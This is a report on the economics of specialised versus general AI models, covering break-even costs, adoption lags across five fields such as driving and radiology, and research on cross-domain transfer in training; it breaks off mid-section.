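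The best-developed estimates of last-mile costs are for computer vision. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates which vision tasks it would pay to automate, rather than which a machine could do. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, sets out the method and the main results. From the O*NET task descriptions, the team identified 414 tasks that computer vision could take over in some way. They surveyed people who do those tasks about how accurate a system would have to be. They then estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing used to build it. Finally, they compared that cost with the wages firms pay for the same work, using US data for 2022, and counted a task as worth automating if a system as accurate as the workers would cost less than they do.

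"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients takes up about 6% of their work, so a camera system that did all of it would save roughly $14,000 a year (5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400), much less than such a system costs. An industrial bakery could save enough to justify the system. The "minimum viable scale" is somewhere between the two, at the size where the system costs the same as the labor it replaces. Each baker's checking costs $2,880 a year, so a system costing, say, $288,000 a year would need 100 bakers to break even.

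For most firms, a model built for a single task would cost more than it saved. According to Brookings, 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses include at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8% include one that would be worth automating. Measured by wages, 23% of the vision work was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and a firm with over a million workers would still leave 15% to people. Cheaper systems would raise the share worth automating only gradually, because each tenfold cut in cost adds about as many percentage points as the one before.

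Spreading a system across firms makes far more difference. If a supplier built each system once and sold it to a whole industry, up to 88% of vision work, measured by pay, would be worth automating, nearly four times as much. The last-mile cost in the earlier formula is partly fixed. Twenty small bakeries can split it if they all check flour in the same way, but firms with incompatible records and procedures must each pay it in full.

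The 88% is an upper estimate, though. It includes the cost of developing the systems but not of selling and administration, and it assumes that suppliers charge competitive prices. Brookings also warns that such platforms could become natural monopolies, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

The 23% could instead be too low as an estimate of how much work AI will affect, because the model covers only replacing workers outright. A bakery might buy a cheaper, less accurate camera that flags doubtful batches for a baker to inspect. High accuracy accounts for much of these systems' cost, so partial automation could be worth the money in many places where full automation isn't.

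The percentages also don't carry over directly to language models. Adapting a vision model generally means collecting and labelling suitable pictures, while an office worker can often adapt a language model by describing the job and attaching a document. For drafting an email, *a* may be a few minutes of someone's time. According to the vision study, its framework should be useful for language models that large organisations have to customise, and for such work it is probably a better guide than Barnett's comparison of a billion with a trillion.

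### Why running costs favour smaller models

The break-even formula covers the cost of building and adapting models but not of running them. A large general model does more computation for each answer than a small one, so its extra cost adds up in a busy service. Barnett therefore expected specialised systems even when foundation models are the cheapest way to create them. Developers would adapt a general model to a task and then shrink it as far as the task allows. He thought a translation model could be shrunk a good deal, while a model that acts as a chief executive might need as much breadth as possible.

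The choice comes down to another break-even point. If setting up a specialist costs *T*, each use of it costs *s*, and each use of the general model costs *g*, the specialist is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds

*T* / (*g* − *s*)

The gap between *g* and *s* can be very large, as in assigning tax codes to products, which a big company may have to do across all its transactions. *Domain-Adaptive Small Language Models for Structured Tax Code Prediction* (2025) reports that a small tuned model on a company's own machines costs about $0.04 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), while commercial language models cost $4 to $5, at least 100 times as much. The figures come from an industry benchmark and exclude the fixed cost of hosting the small model, which a low-volume user would struggle to recover.

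Suppose preparing the data, tuning the model and setting up the machines costs $50,000, and the commercial general model costs $4.50 per million tokens. The specialized model saves $4.46 per million, so it pays for itself after about 11 billion tokens, or 56 million product descriptions at 200 tokens each. A multinational retailer might need that many, but a local wholesaler would spend less with the general model, even at 100 times the price per use.

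The same calculation applies to tools that suggest the next lines of a program. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) compares the costs of a small model tuned on one organisation's code and a generic model 12.5 times its size. The larger model takes longer to produce each suggestion and so costs more to run, but the smaller one is cheaper overall only once those savings exceed the cost of tuning it, which the researchers calculated from Google Cloud's rental rates. The tuning cost depends on how much code the organisation has, and the tuning sets ranged from about 146,000 to 888,000 examples. The break-even point therefore differs between organisations, even for the same product.

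Specialist models also compete with small general models, which need no tuning and have become quite good. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the sort of tasks that people are paid to do in online experiments. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 82.5% of answers correct at an average of less than $0.25 per task. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 78% right for $0.03 per task. If the tax-coding company could buy a general model at an eighth of the earlier price, it would need about 480 million descriptions, rather than 56 million, before its specialist model paid off. Cheap general models may therefore take over some of the work that would otherwise justify tuning.

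Whether the larger model is worth its price depends on what a mistake costs. In these tests it cost up to $0.22 more per task and made 4.5 fewer mistakes per 100 tasks. An extra $0.22 is worth paying if a mistake costs more than about $4.90 (0.22 / 0.045), assuming nobody catches the mistakes first. A wrong label on a holiday photo costs much less than that and a missed drug interaction far more, so a photo library and a hospital could reasonably choose different models. The cheapest models in the comparison got only 58% to 60% right, so for most purposes somebody would have to check their answers, which could easily cost more than the $0.22.

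Model designers have also found ways to run only part of a large model at a time. In a "mixture of experts", a small component directs each input to a few sections of the network. Drexler cited work from 2017 in which this made a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation. A general model built this way can be very large and still fairly cheap to run, though its owner has to keep all of it in memory. A specialist model keeps its advantage mainly where the same narrow operation repeats millions of times, as in tax coding. A small law firm that asks a few dozen different questions a day would rarely use any one specialist model enough to justify its cost.

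## Specialised and general systems in five fields

If cost determines whether specialised or general systems are used, separately built specialised systems should remain in use only where adapting a shared model is expensive or doesn't work. Driving, radiology, weather forecasting, expert text work and software differ enough to test this idea. Two dates matter for each field. The first convincing demonstration is the earliest public result in which a system did the core of a task to a useful standard under test conditions. First routine use is when an organisation made such a system part of its ordinary service. Choosing these dates takes some judgement, and in driving a different choice changes the gap between them by eight years.

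### Driving

In November 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars on a disused air base in California. Six cars finished the 60-mile course while obeying traffic rules and avoiding other vehicles. In 2009 Google started its own project with engineers from the leading teams, which later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in one of the project's cars. In October 2020, 13 years after the race, Waymo opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in the Phoenix suburbs.

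Most of the growth came later. Waymo says it went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by the end of October it was in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

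The cities differ a lot in size. The fleet sizes and service areas below come from a Bloomberg breakdown that Herger (2026) relays in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, and most are lower bounds. The mileage is the difference between the totals Waymo published for December 2025 and June 2026.

| City | Robotaxis, September 2026 | Service area (square miles) | Miles without a driver, January–June 2026 |
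|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,200 | 330 | 28.9 million |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 29.2 million |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 23.5 million |
| Austin | 300 | 150 | 10.3 million |
| Atlanta | 200 | 100 | At most 8.6 million |
| Miami | 200 | 100 | – |
| Nashville | 100 | 60 | – |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | – |
| Orlando, Houston | 50 each | 60 and 50 | – |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Dozens each | 50 to 60 each | – |

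In late October, Waymo was already adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas across five cities, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

The best trip counts are for California, where operators must report them to the state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts Waymo's September 2026 total there at 1,528,823 rides, or about 357,000 a week. That is 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April. California had about 330,000 rides a week in April, so it probably accounted for around two-thirds of Waymo's rides when the company announced its total of 500,000 a week. If the fleet sizes are roughly right, Waymo's cars in California average at most 24 rides a day each.

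These cars are in routine use, but the service around them is still expensive to run. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California between July and September had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, compared with about 13.5 billion trips for Uber, though Uber's total is worldwide and includes deliveries.

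China has a service of similar reach. Baidu's Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October 2026, some of them only for testing, according to *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese news report on the company's results (杨, 2026). Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously in the third quarter, less than Waymo drove in California alone.

General models have so far not replaced specialised driving systems. In 2024, Waymo's researchers introduced EMMA, a driving system built on Google's general model Gemini. EMMA predicted the paths of vehicles well on standard tests, but it could process only a few camera frames at a time, did not use the laser and radar sensors that measure distance, and needed a lot of computing power.

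Ideas from foundation models have reached driving in another way. Baidu now trains its robotaxis partly in Apollo World, a model that generates simulated roads along with the camera and laser readings a car would get from them. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports Baidu's claim of up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day. It also reports that Tesla trains a single network on video of people driving. Both models are large and learn from a great deal of data, but all of it is about driving.

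### Radiology

Radiology had narrow AI long before deep learning. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and most American screening clinics later used software of this kind. The software doesn't seem to have helped, since Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no improvement in accuracy when they compared mammograms from about 324,000 women, some read with such software and some without.

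The deep-learning tools began with results like *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), in which a network trained on 112,120 chest X-rays beat the average of four radiologists at spotting pneumonia. The study had weaknesses, since the training labels came from software that scanned written reports and the radiologists saw no patient histories. By 2020, though, about 30% of radiologists in an American College of Radiology survey were using AI in their practice. In a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members, the share was 48%, up from 20% in 2018. People who use AI may be more willing to answer such surveys, so the true shares could be lower.

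The supply of tools has grown much faster. The FDA authorised an average of 1.8 AI devices a year from 1995 to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company release about a peer-reviewed study led by the company's founder. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025. Mesko's *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the total for all specialties had passed 1,600 by September 2026.

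Nearly all of these are narrow systems in the strict sense. In one week of October 2026, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) covered newly cleared software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans, and brain-scan software that may help predict which patients with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. A month later, Diagnostic Imaging covered a program that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. The industry is also fragmented, with 502 of the 740 companies on the FDA's list having only one device.

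It is much less clear whether the tools help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials and publications on every AI device cleared up to early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start, and three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The share was lower in radiology, which had 78% of the devices, but only 1% of those were linked to prospective trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

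Demand for radiologists has gone up. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Mousa (2025), in *The Algorithm Will See You Now*, reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high and that average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. One reason demand hasn't fallen is that reading scans is only part of the job. A study of three hospitals that Mousa cites found that it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest went on work such as supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. These figures show that a tool can match people at a task without reducing the need for them, but they don't show that AI raised demand, because demand for scans has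 also grown for reasons unrelated to AI.

General models can read scans too, but in 2025 they were not good at it. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) gave 50 difficult cases to people and models. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro got about half right, so the gap is closing quickly.

Regulation would slow a switch to general models even if they caught up with specialised ones. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route that requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This suits software with one input and one kind of answer. A device built on generative AI may take open-ended requests, do several subtasks and give varying answers. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA considers the intended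 use of such a device harder to confine for these reasons. In August 2026 the agency raised the idea of assessing these devices for competence, much as medical training assesses doctors. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) emphasises that this was a discussion paper, not draft policy.

Some developers build specialised tools on more general models. In 2025 the FDA cleared a rib-fracture detector that the company Aidoc had built on its own foundation model for medical images. The FDA authorised a single-purpose tool, but Aidoc can reuse the underlying model for the next one.

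### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, AI had to beat an established method based on physics. A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasters produce this estimate by combining satellite, aircraft and ground observations with a recent forecast, a step called data assimilation. A supercomputer then uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change.

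A machine-learned model replaces only the second step. It learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. In November 2022, Huawei researchers published Pangu-Weather, which they found more accurate than the leading physical model on every variable they tested, up to a week ahead. The physical model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation supported by 34 countries. Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed a month later and beat the same physical model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

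These comparisons used single forecasts, but forecasters rely heavily on ensembles, which are many runs from slightly different starting points, used to show how uncertain a forecast is. Price and colleagues (2024) compared ensembles and found that GenCast's beat ECMWF's on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

ECMWF put its machine-learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025, just over two years after Pangu-Weather. ECMWF reported that AIFS outperformed its physical model by up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The US agency NOAA followed in December 2025. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that NOAA's main AI model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing its physical model needs. The agency thinks its new systems may extend the useful range of forecasts by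 18 to 24 hours. The computing figure excludes training, and the agency was still working on the models' hurricane forecasts.

The physical models are still running. NOAA's supplied most of the data that its AI learned from, and a deputy director there credited much of the AI's skill to that data. ECMWF also runs both kinds and upgraded them together in May 2026, according to Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The physical model got better at forecasting heavy local rain, and the AI model began to forecast waves and snow cover.

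AI models also still need the physical system for their starting point, because those now in operation depend on conventional data assimilation (ECMWF, *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*). That may change, since in November 2026 ECMWF began producing real-time forecasts directly from observations, without first estimating the state of the atmosphere (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). It has also extended machine learning to experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

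None of these forecasts comes from a general language model. ECMWF has found another use for such models, and *From question to forecast* (Modigliani, Pidduck and Quintino, 2026) describes the centre's work on helping AI agents find and use the right weather data. The agent answers the user's question using forecasts from a specialised system.

Within the field, however, models have become broader. Bodnar and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's Aurora on over a million hours of varied atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it for air quality, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and detailed weather forecasts. Aurora follows the foundation-model approach, but it covers only the Earth system.

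### Expert text in medicine and finance

Language models reached medicine and finance at almost the same time, and the first prominent systems in both fields were specialised. In December 2022, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google presented Med-PaLM in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. They started with a version of Google's general PaLM model that had scored 67.6% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and tuned it with examples from clinicians. Doctors judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's long answers consistent with scientific consensus, compared with 61.9% before the tuning and 92.9% for answers written by clinicians. A successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA in May 2023.

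Bloomberg, the financial data company, went further and trained a model from scratch. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The model beat open models of similar or larger size on financial tasks and did about as well on general ones. This result looked like good evidence that each sector would build its own model.

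That evidence was outdated within a few months. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared published BloombergGPT results with those of general models. On questions that required calculations from financial reports over several turns of conversation, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better than GPT-4 at identifying the names of people, places and organisations, but an older statistical model trained only for that task beat them both.

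The same thing happened in medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) got GPT-4 to score 90.2% on MedQA without any extra medical training. For each exam question, they gave the model similar solved questions as examples and had it reason step by step. They then repeated the question several times with the answer options in different orders and took the most common answer.

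GPT-4 was probably a much larger model than its rivals, so these results don't isolate the effect of specialising. Jeong and colleagues (2024) isolated it by comparing public medical models with the general models they were built from. With prompts chosen separately for each model, the medical version was better in 12.1% of the comparisons, worse in 38.2% and statistically tied in the rest. Extra medical training therefore often didn't improve performance, presumably because the general models' training data already included so much medical text.

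Later comparisons test products, which makes them more relevant to buyers. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared two AI tools sold to clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better on a 1,000-item test, and GPT-5 came first. Half of the items came from MedQA, which has been public for years, and the other half from a benchmark that OpenAI made. Neither benchmark gives much credit for answers that a doctor can trace to a trusted source, which are the main thing the clinical tools offer.

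Specialised models still have a cost advantage. Google's MedGemma, a 2025 model with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on MedQA, within three points of the general model DeepSeek R1, at about a tenth of the running cost. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines may well prefer it. But MedGemma was adapted from Gemma 3, a general model, so it doesn't support a return to developing specialised models separately from general ones.

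The first large-scale uses also relied on general models, but for simpler tasks than the tests suggested. In September 2023, Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant built on GPT-4, mainly to find and summarise the bank's own research. In August 2024, the US health provider Kaiser Permanente gave doctors across 40 hospitals access to Abridge, which drafts notes from recorded appointments.

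### Software

Programming had narrow tools first as well. In 2018 Microsoft announced IntelliCode, which ranked the suggestions a code editor already offered. But the systems that changed programmers' work came from general models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant based on Codex, in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later.

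At that point the specialist was clearly better than the general model it came from, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected code models to develop separately. But in March 2023 OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models from its developer service and directed customers to its general chat models, which by then wrote better code. Developers had also started training every general model on large amounts of code, so the specialist's training data became part of the general model's.

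Suppliers then built coding products on top of general models. An assistant such as Cursor or Claude Code lets a model read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again. Some of these models have had extra training for coding, which makes them specialists in this report's sense, but they start from a general model and the supplier can replace them when a better one comes out. Microsoft reported in July 2025 that 20 million people had used Copilot at some point.

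The laboratories' figures for their own use are higher but hard to compare. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and a year later that the share was nearly half. In October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was writing about 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. These companies sell the tools, and outsiders can't check their figures. They also count AI-written code differently. If a programmer accepts a suggested line and rewrites half of it, one company might count the whole line and another none of it. Even an accurate figure for code wouldn't measure AI's share of the work, since programmers also decide what to build and check that the code does what they intended.

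### Dates and lags

Medicine and finance have separate rows below because their dates differ.

| Field | First convincing demonstration | First routine use | Lag | What general models did to the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | November 2007, DARPA race | October 2020, public driverless rides in Phoenix | 12 years 11 months | Left it alone |
| Radiology | November 2017, CheXNet | 2020, about 30% of surveyed US radiologists | About 3 years | Mostly left it alone |
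| Weather | November 2022, Pangu-Weather | February 2025, AIFS at ECMWF | 2 years 3 months | Left it alone |
| Medical text | December 2022, Med-PaLM | August 2024, note-writing at Kaiser Permanente | 1 year 8 months | Replaced it for most uses |
| Financial text | March 2023, BloombergGPT | September 2023, Morgan Stanley's assistant | 6 months | Replaced it for most uses |
| Software | July 2021, Codex | June 2022, Copilot on general sale | 11 months | Absorbed it |

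The lags are shorter for later demonstrations, but this isn't good evidence that adoption is speeding up. A system that first worked in 2022 can be on the list only if it came into use within four years, while one from 2007 had much longer. The list also leaves out technologies that worked in a laboratory but never reached customers. Five fields chosen in this way cannot establish a rate of adoption for the economy.

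The two dates in a row don't always refer to the same task either. Med-PaLM answered exam questions, while Kaiser Permanente's software writes up appointments. The match is closest in weather, where the demonstrations and the service involve almost the same forecast. It is weakest in driving, and counting from Mahan's ride in 2015 would cut that lag to five years.

### Where specialists have lasted

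Driving, radiology and weather have followed only the first half of the expected sequence, in which fields get their own narrow tools before a general system can do the work, and those tools are then combined to make one. Radiology has over a thousand separate tools, but nobody has combined them into a general radiology system. The broader systems in these fields, such as Aurora and Aidoc's model, came from training on more varied data. Software and expert text followed the opposite sequence. Specialised systems led for a short period, but then general models took the lead and developers built tools on them.

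The five fields match the sequence in which both things happen at different speeds. That match means little unless the two groups of fields differ in something besides the outcome, and the most obvious candidate is the data. The knowledge a lawyer, banker or programmer uses is mostly in writing, and a great deal of it is public, so a developer who trains a model on the web gets much of it without trying to. The web doesn't contain the air pressure over the Atlantic every six hours since 1979, or what a car's laser sensor picks up when a cyclist swerves. Someone has to collect those readings with instruments. A general model without them has little to adapt, so the last mile makes up almost all of the total in the cost formula.

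The effect of certification is harder to judge because tasks that require it often require special data too. A robotaxi company, for example, needs both permits and sensors. Weather forecasting helps separate the two, because specialised models have lasted there even though no regulator licenses them. In medicine, the same hospital may use a certified single-purpose program to check a scan and a general model to write up the appointment, under the same doctors and liability law. The FDA's list excludes much of the software that only handles paperwork. Whether a sector is regulated is therefore a poor guide to which kind of AI it will use, and it is more useful to look at whether a particular task needs approval.

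These explanations came after the outcomes, so they should be tested on a case that is still undecided. Radiology is the best one available. Its images come from special machines, but they are digital, hospitals have huge archives of them, and general models already accept pictures as input. If special data protects the specialised tools, general models should overtake them once developers get access to enough scans. If certification matters more, hundreds of single-purpose tools should remain in use even after general models read scans better, at least until the FDA decides how to approve a device that does many things.

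## Training one model on many fields

If a general model could make up for a shortage of data in one field by training on others, that shortage would do less to protect specialised tools from competition. A radiology model might learn about shapes from ordinary photographs and about anatomy from textbooks, and then need far fewer scans. If this works well, one model could improve in many sectors at once, including some with little data. Otherwise, each sector has to wait for its own data, even when they all use the same model.

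### How fields help or hinder one another

A neural network turns each input into internal patterns of numbers, called representations, and computes its answer from them. Some representations are useful in more than one field. A model that learns to track who owes what to whom in contracts can do the same with a set of accounts. Training one model on several fields also gives it more examples of whatever the fields share. A law firm may have only 5,000 leases, but the model can learn about dates, sums and English grammar from other text and use the leases to learn what is specific to them. Methods of reasoning can carry over too. For example, splitting a problem into cases helps with both finding bugs and proving theorems.

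Training on one field can also make a model worse at another, because the model has a fixed number of parameters and every field's examples adjust the same ones. A change that helps it write terse computer code may make its conversation worse.

The net effect on a field is the difference between two scores:

transfer = score after joint training − score after single-field training, at equal compute

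Suppose a developer has 100 hours of computing and wants a model that answers chemistry questions. A model trained only on chemistry for all 100 hours scores 60%. A model trained for 50 hours on chemistry and 50 on physics scores 64% on the same test, so transfer is +4 points. If the mixed model had scored 55%, transfer would have been −5 points, and a negative result like this is called interference.

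This test is demanding because an hour of physics training has to improve the model's chemistry more than the hour of chemistry training it replaces. A developer who wants both skills would more sensibly compare one model trained for 200 hours with two specialists trained for 100 hours each. Total computing is still equal, but the joint model now gets as much chemistry training as the chemistry specialist. The same pair of fields could therefore show interference on a budget of 100 hours and transfer on a budget of 200. Many published comparisons match neither budget and just add the other field's data, so some of the reported transfer may come from extra training alone.

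### A scaling law for mixed data

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, tried to predict when different kinds of data help each other. They ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds, including text, speech, images, code and molecules written as strings of symbols. They converted everything into tokens so that a single model could learn to predict all of it. Their measure was the loss, which falls as a model's predictions improve. For a model trained on one kind of data, *j*, they used an existing formula:

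*L*(*N*, *D*ⱼ) = *E*ⱼ + *A*ⱼ / *N*^*α*ⱼ + *B*ⱼ / *D*ⱼ^*β*ⱼ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D*ⱼ the number of training tokens. *E*ⱼ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the costs of having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as *N* and *D*ⱼ grow. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, *i* and *j*, the law becomes

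*L*(*N*, *D*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ) = ½ [*L*(*N*, *D*ᵢ) + *L*(*N*, *D*ⱼ)] − *C*ᵢⱼ + *A*ᵢⱼ / *N*^*α*ᵢⱼ + *B*ᵢⱼ / (*D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ)^*β*ᵢⱼ

The part with the ½ is the average loss of two separate models. *C*ᵢⱼ is the most that joint training can lower that average by using information the two kinds of data share. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the two kinds of data. Joint training produces synergy when *C*ᵢⱼ is larger than the sum of those two terms. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where they are equal the "competition barrier".

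For illustration, suppose *C*ᵢⱼ is 0.10. In a small model, the competition terms might be 0.12 and 0.05, so the joint model's loss would be 0.07 higher than the specialists' average. In a larger model with more data, the terms might fall to 0.04 and 0.03, and the joint model's loss would be 0.03 lower than that average.

Aghajanyan and colleagues used their fitted law to estimate the model size and amount of data at which a joint speech and text model would outperform separate models with the least compute. The estimate was about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on both kinds of data, and it did better than separate speech and text models of the same size, as predicted. Smaller joint models tended to learn one kind of data at a time. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, speech predictions stopped improving for about 15,000 training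 steps. Pauses like this became less common as the models grew.

However, the formula partly guarantees the optimistic result. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the formula treats synergy as a constant, while the penalty from competition shrinks with scale. Any pair of data types with a positive *C*ᵢⱼ must therefore pass the barrier eventually. Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the law to seven pairs but tested this prediction at full size on only one.

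Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, use a formula without a permanent bonus. In theirs, adding a second kind of data changes how much each token of the first kind is worth:

effective tokens = actual tokens × exp(*v* × *h*)

where *h* is the second kind's share of the mixture and *v* is positive for transfer and negative for interference. They estimated *v* in each direction from 268 experiments on models of up to 8.3 billion parameters.

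| Data added to the mixture | Effect on text | Effect on images | Effect on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Audio | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |

If images make up half the mixture, an audio token is worth about two-thirds as much as it would be alone (exp(−0.795 × 0.5) = 0.67). The two positive figures vary so much between fits that Khandelwal and colleagues treat them as zero, so the table has no clear case of transfer.

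The image column combines two opposite effects, though. When image tasks were fitted separately, text had an effect of +0.40 on understanding pictures and −0.72 on generating them. Whether text helps with images therefore depends on whether the model has to describe an X-ray or generate one, and hospitals mostly need descriptions.

Sharing parameters can also reduce performance. When text makes up a tenth of the training mixture, the model performs on text as if it had only 66% of its parameters. At the same share, the figure is 47% for images and 19% for audio.

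The two formulas give different predictions for very large models. With a constant synergy term, joint training keeps its advantage at any model size. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, transfer and interference both fade with scale, so joint and separate models end up equally good. Current frontier models are probably much larger than any in these experiments, so the disagreement matters for them, but the experiments can't settle it.

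### Robots

Robot data is especially scarce because someone usually has to record a machine doing the task, so developers have tried hard to make use of other data. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 control tasks, such as playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm, as well as on text and images. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks. This showed that one fairly small network could learn many skills, but learning some skills didn't necessarily help with others. When DeepMind adapted versions of the model to new tasks, earlier training on other data did not help with the Atari game Boxing, probably because its screen looks so different from the rest of the data.

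Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project by Google DeepMind and a group of academic laboratories, pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For laboratories with little data, a small model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods. For robots with a lot of data, the small model did no better than one trained on that robot alone, but a model with 55 billion parameters did better, which is consistent with a competition barrier in robotics.

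The models of 2025 relied even more on data from other sources. Physical Intelligence, a US robotics company, said in April that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing housework. When the company left out recordings from other kinds of robot, performance fell markedly, which is fairly direct evidence of transfer. Later that year, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could do tasks on a humanoid robot that it had been trained to do only on a two-armed tabletop robot. Both results come from the companies that built the models.

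### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Language models offer a cleaner test, because researchers can take a finished model, train it further on one subject and measure its performance on others. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training increases the likelihood of the kinds of answers that earn a reward. Mathematics and code are convenient subjects because a program can check the answers.

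Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. The training method seemed to make the difference. To check this, they trained the same starting model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics in two ways, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. Both versions got much better at mathematics. On programming problems, reinforcement learning raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. Instruction-following scores were 69.2% before training, 70.0% after reinforcement learning and 42.3% after imitation.

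*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) also reports little harm from reinforcement learning, in a smaller comparison. After training on mathematics, two small models scored the same or slightly higher in general reasoning and coding.

But the result depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B with reinforcement learning on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table shows changes from each starting model in percentage points. The 2025 column is from Huan and colleagues' experiment, and the 2026 columns are from the repeat.

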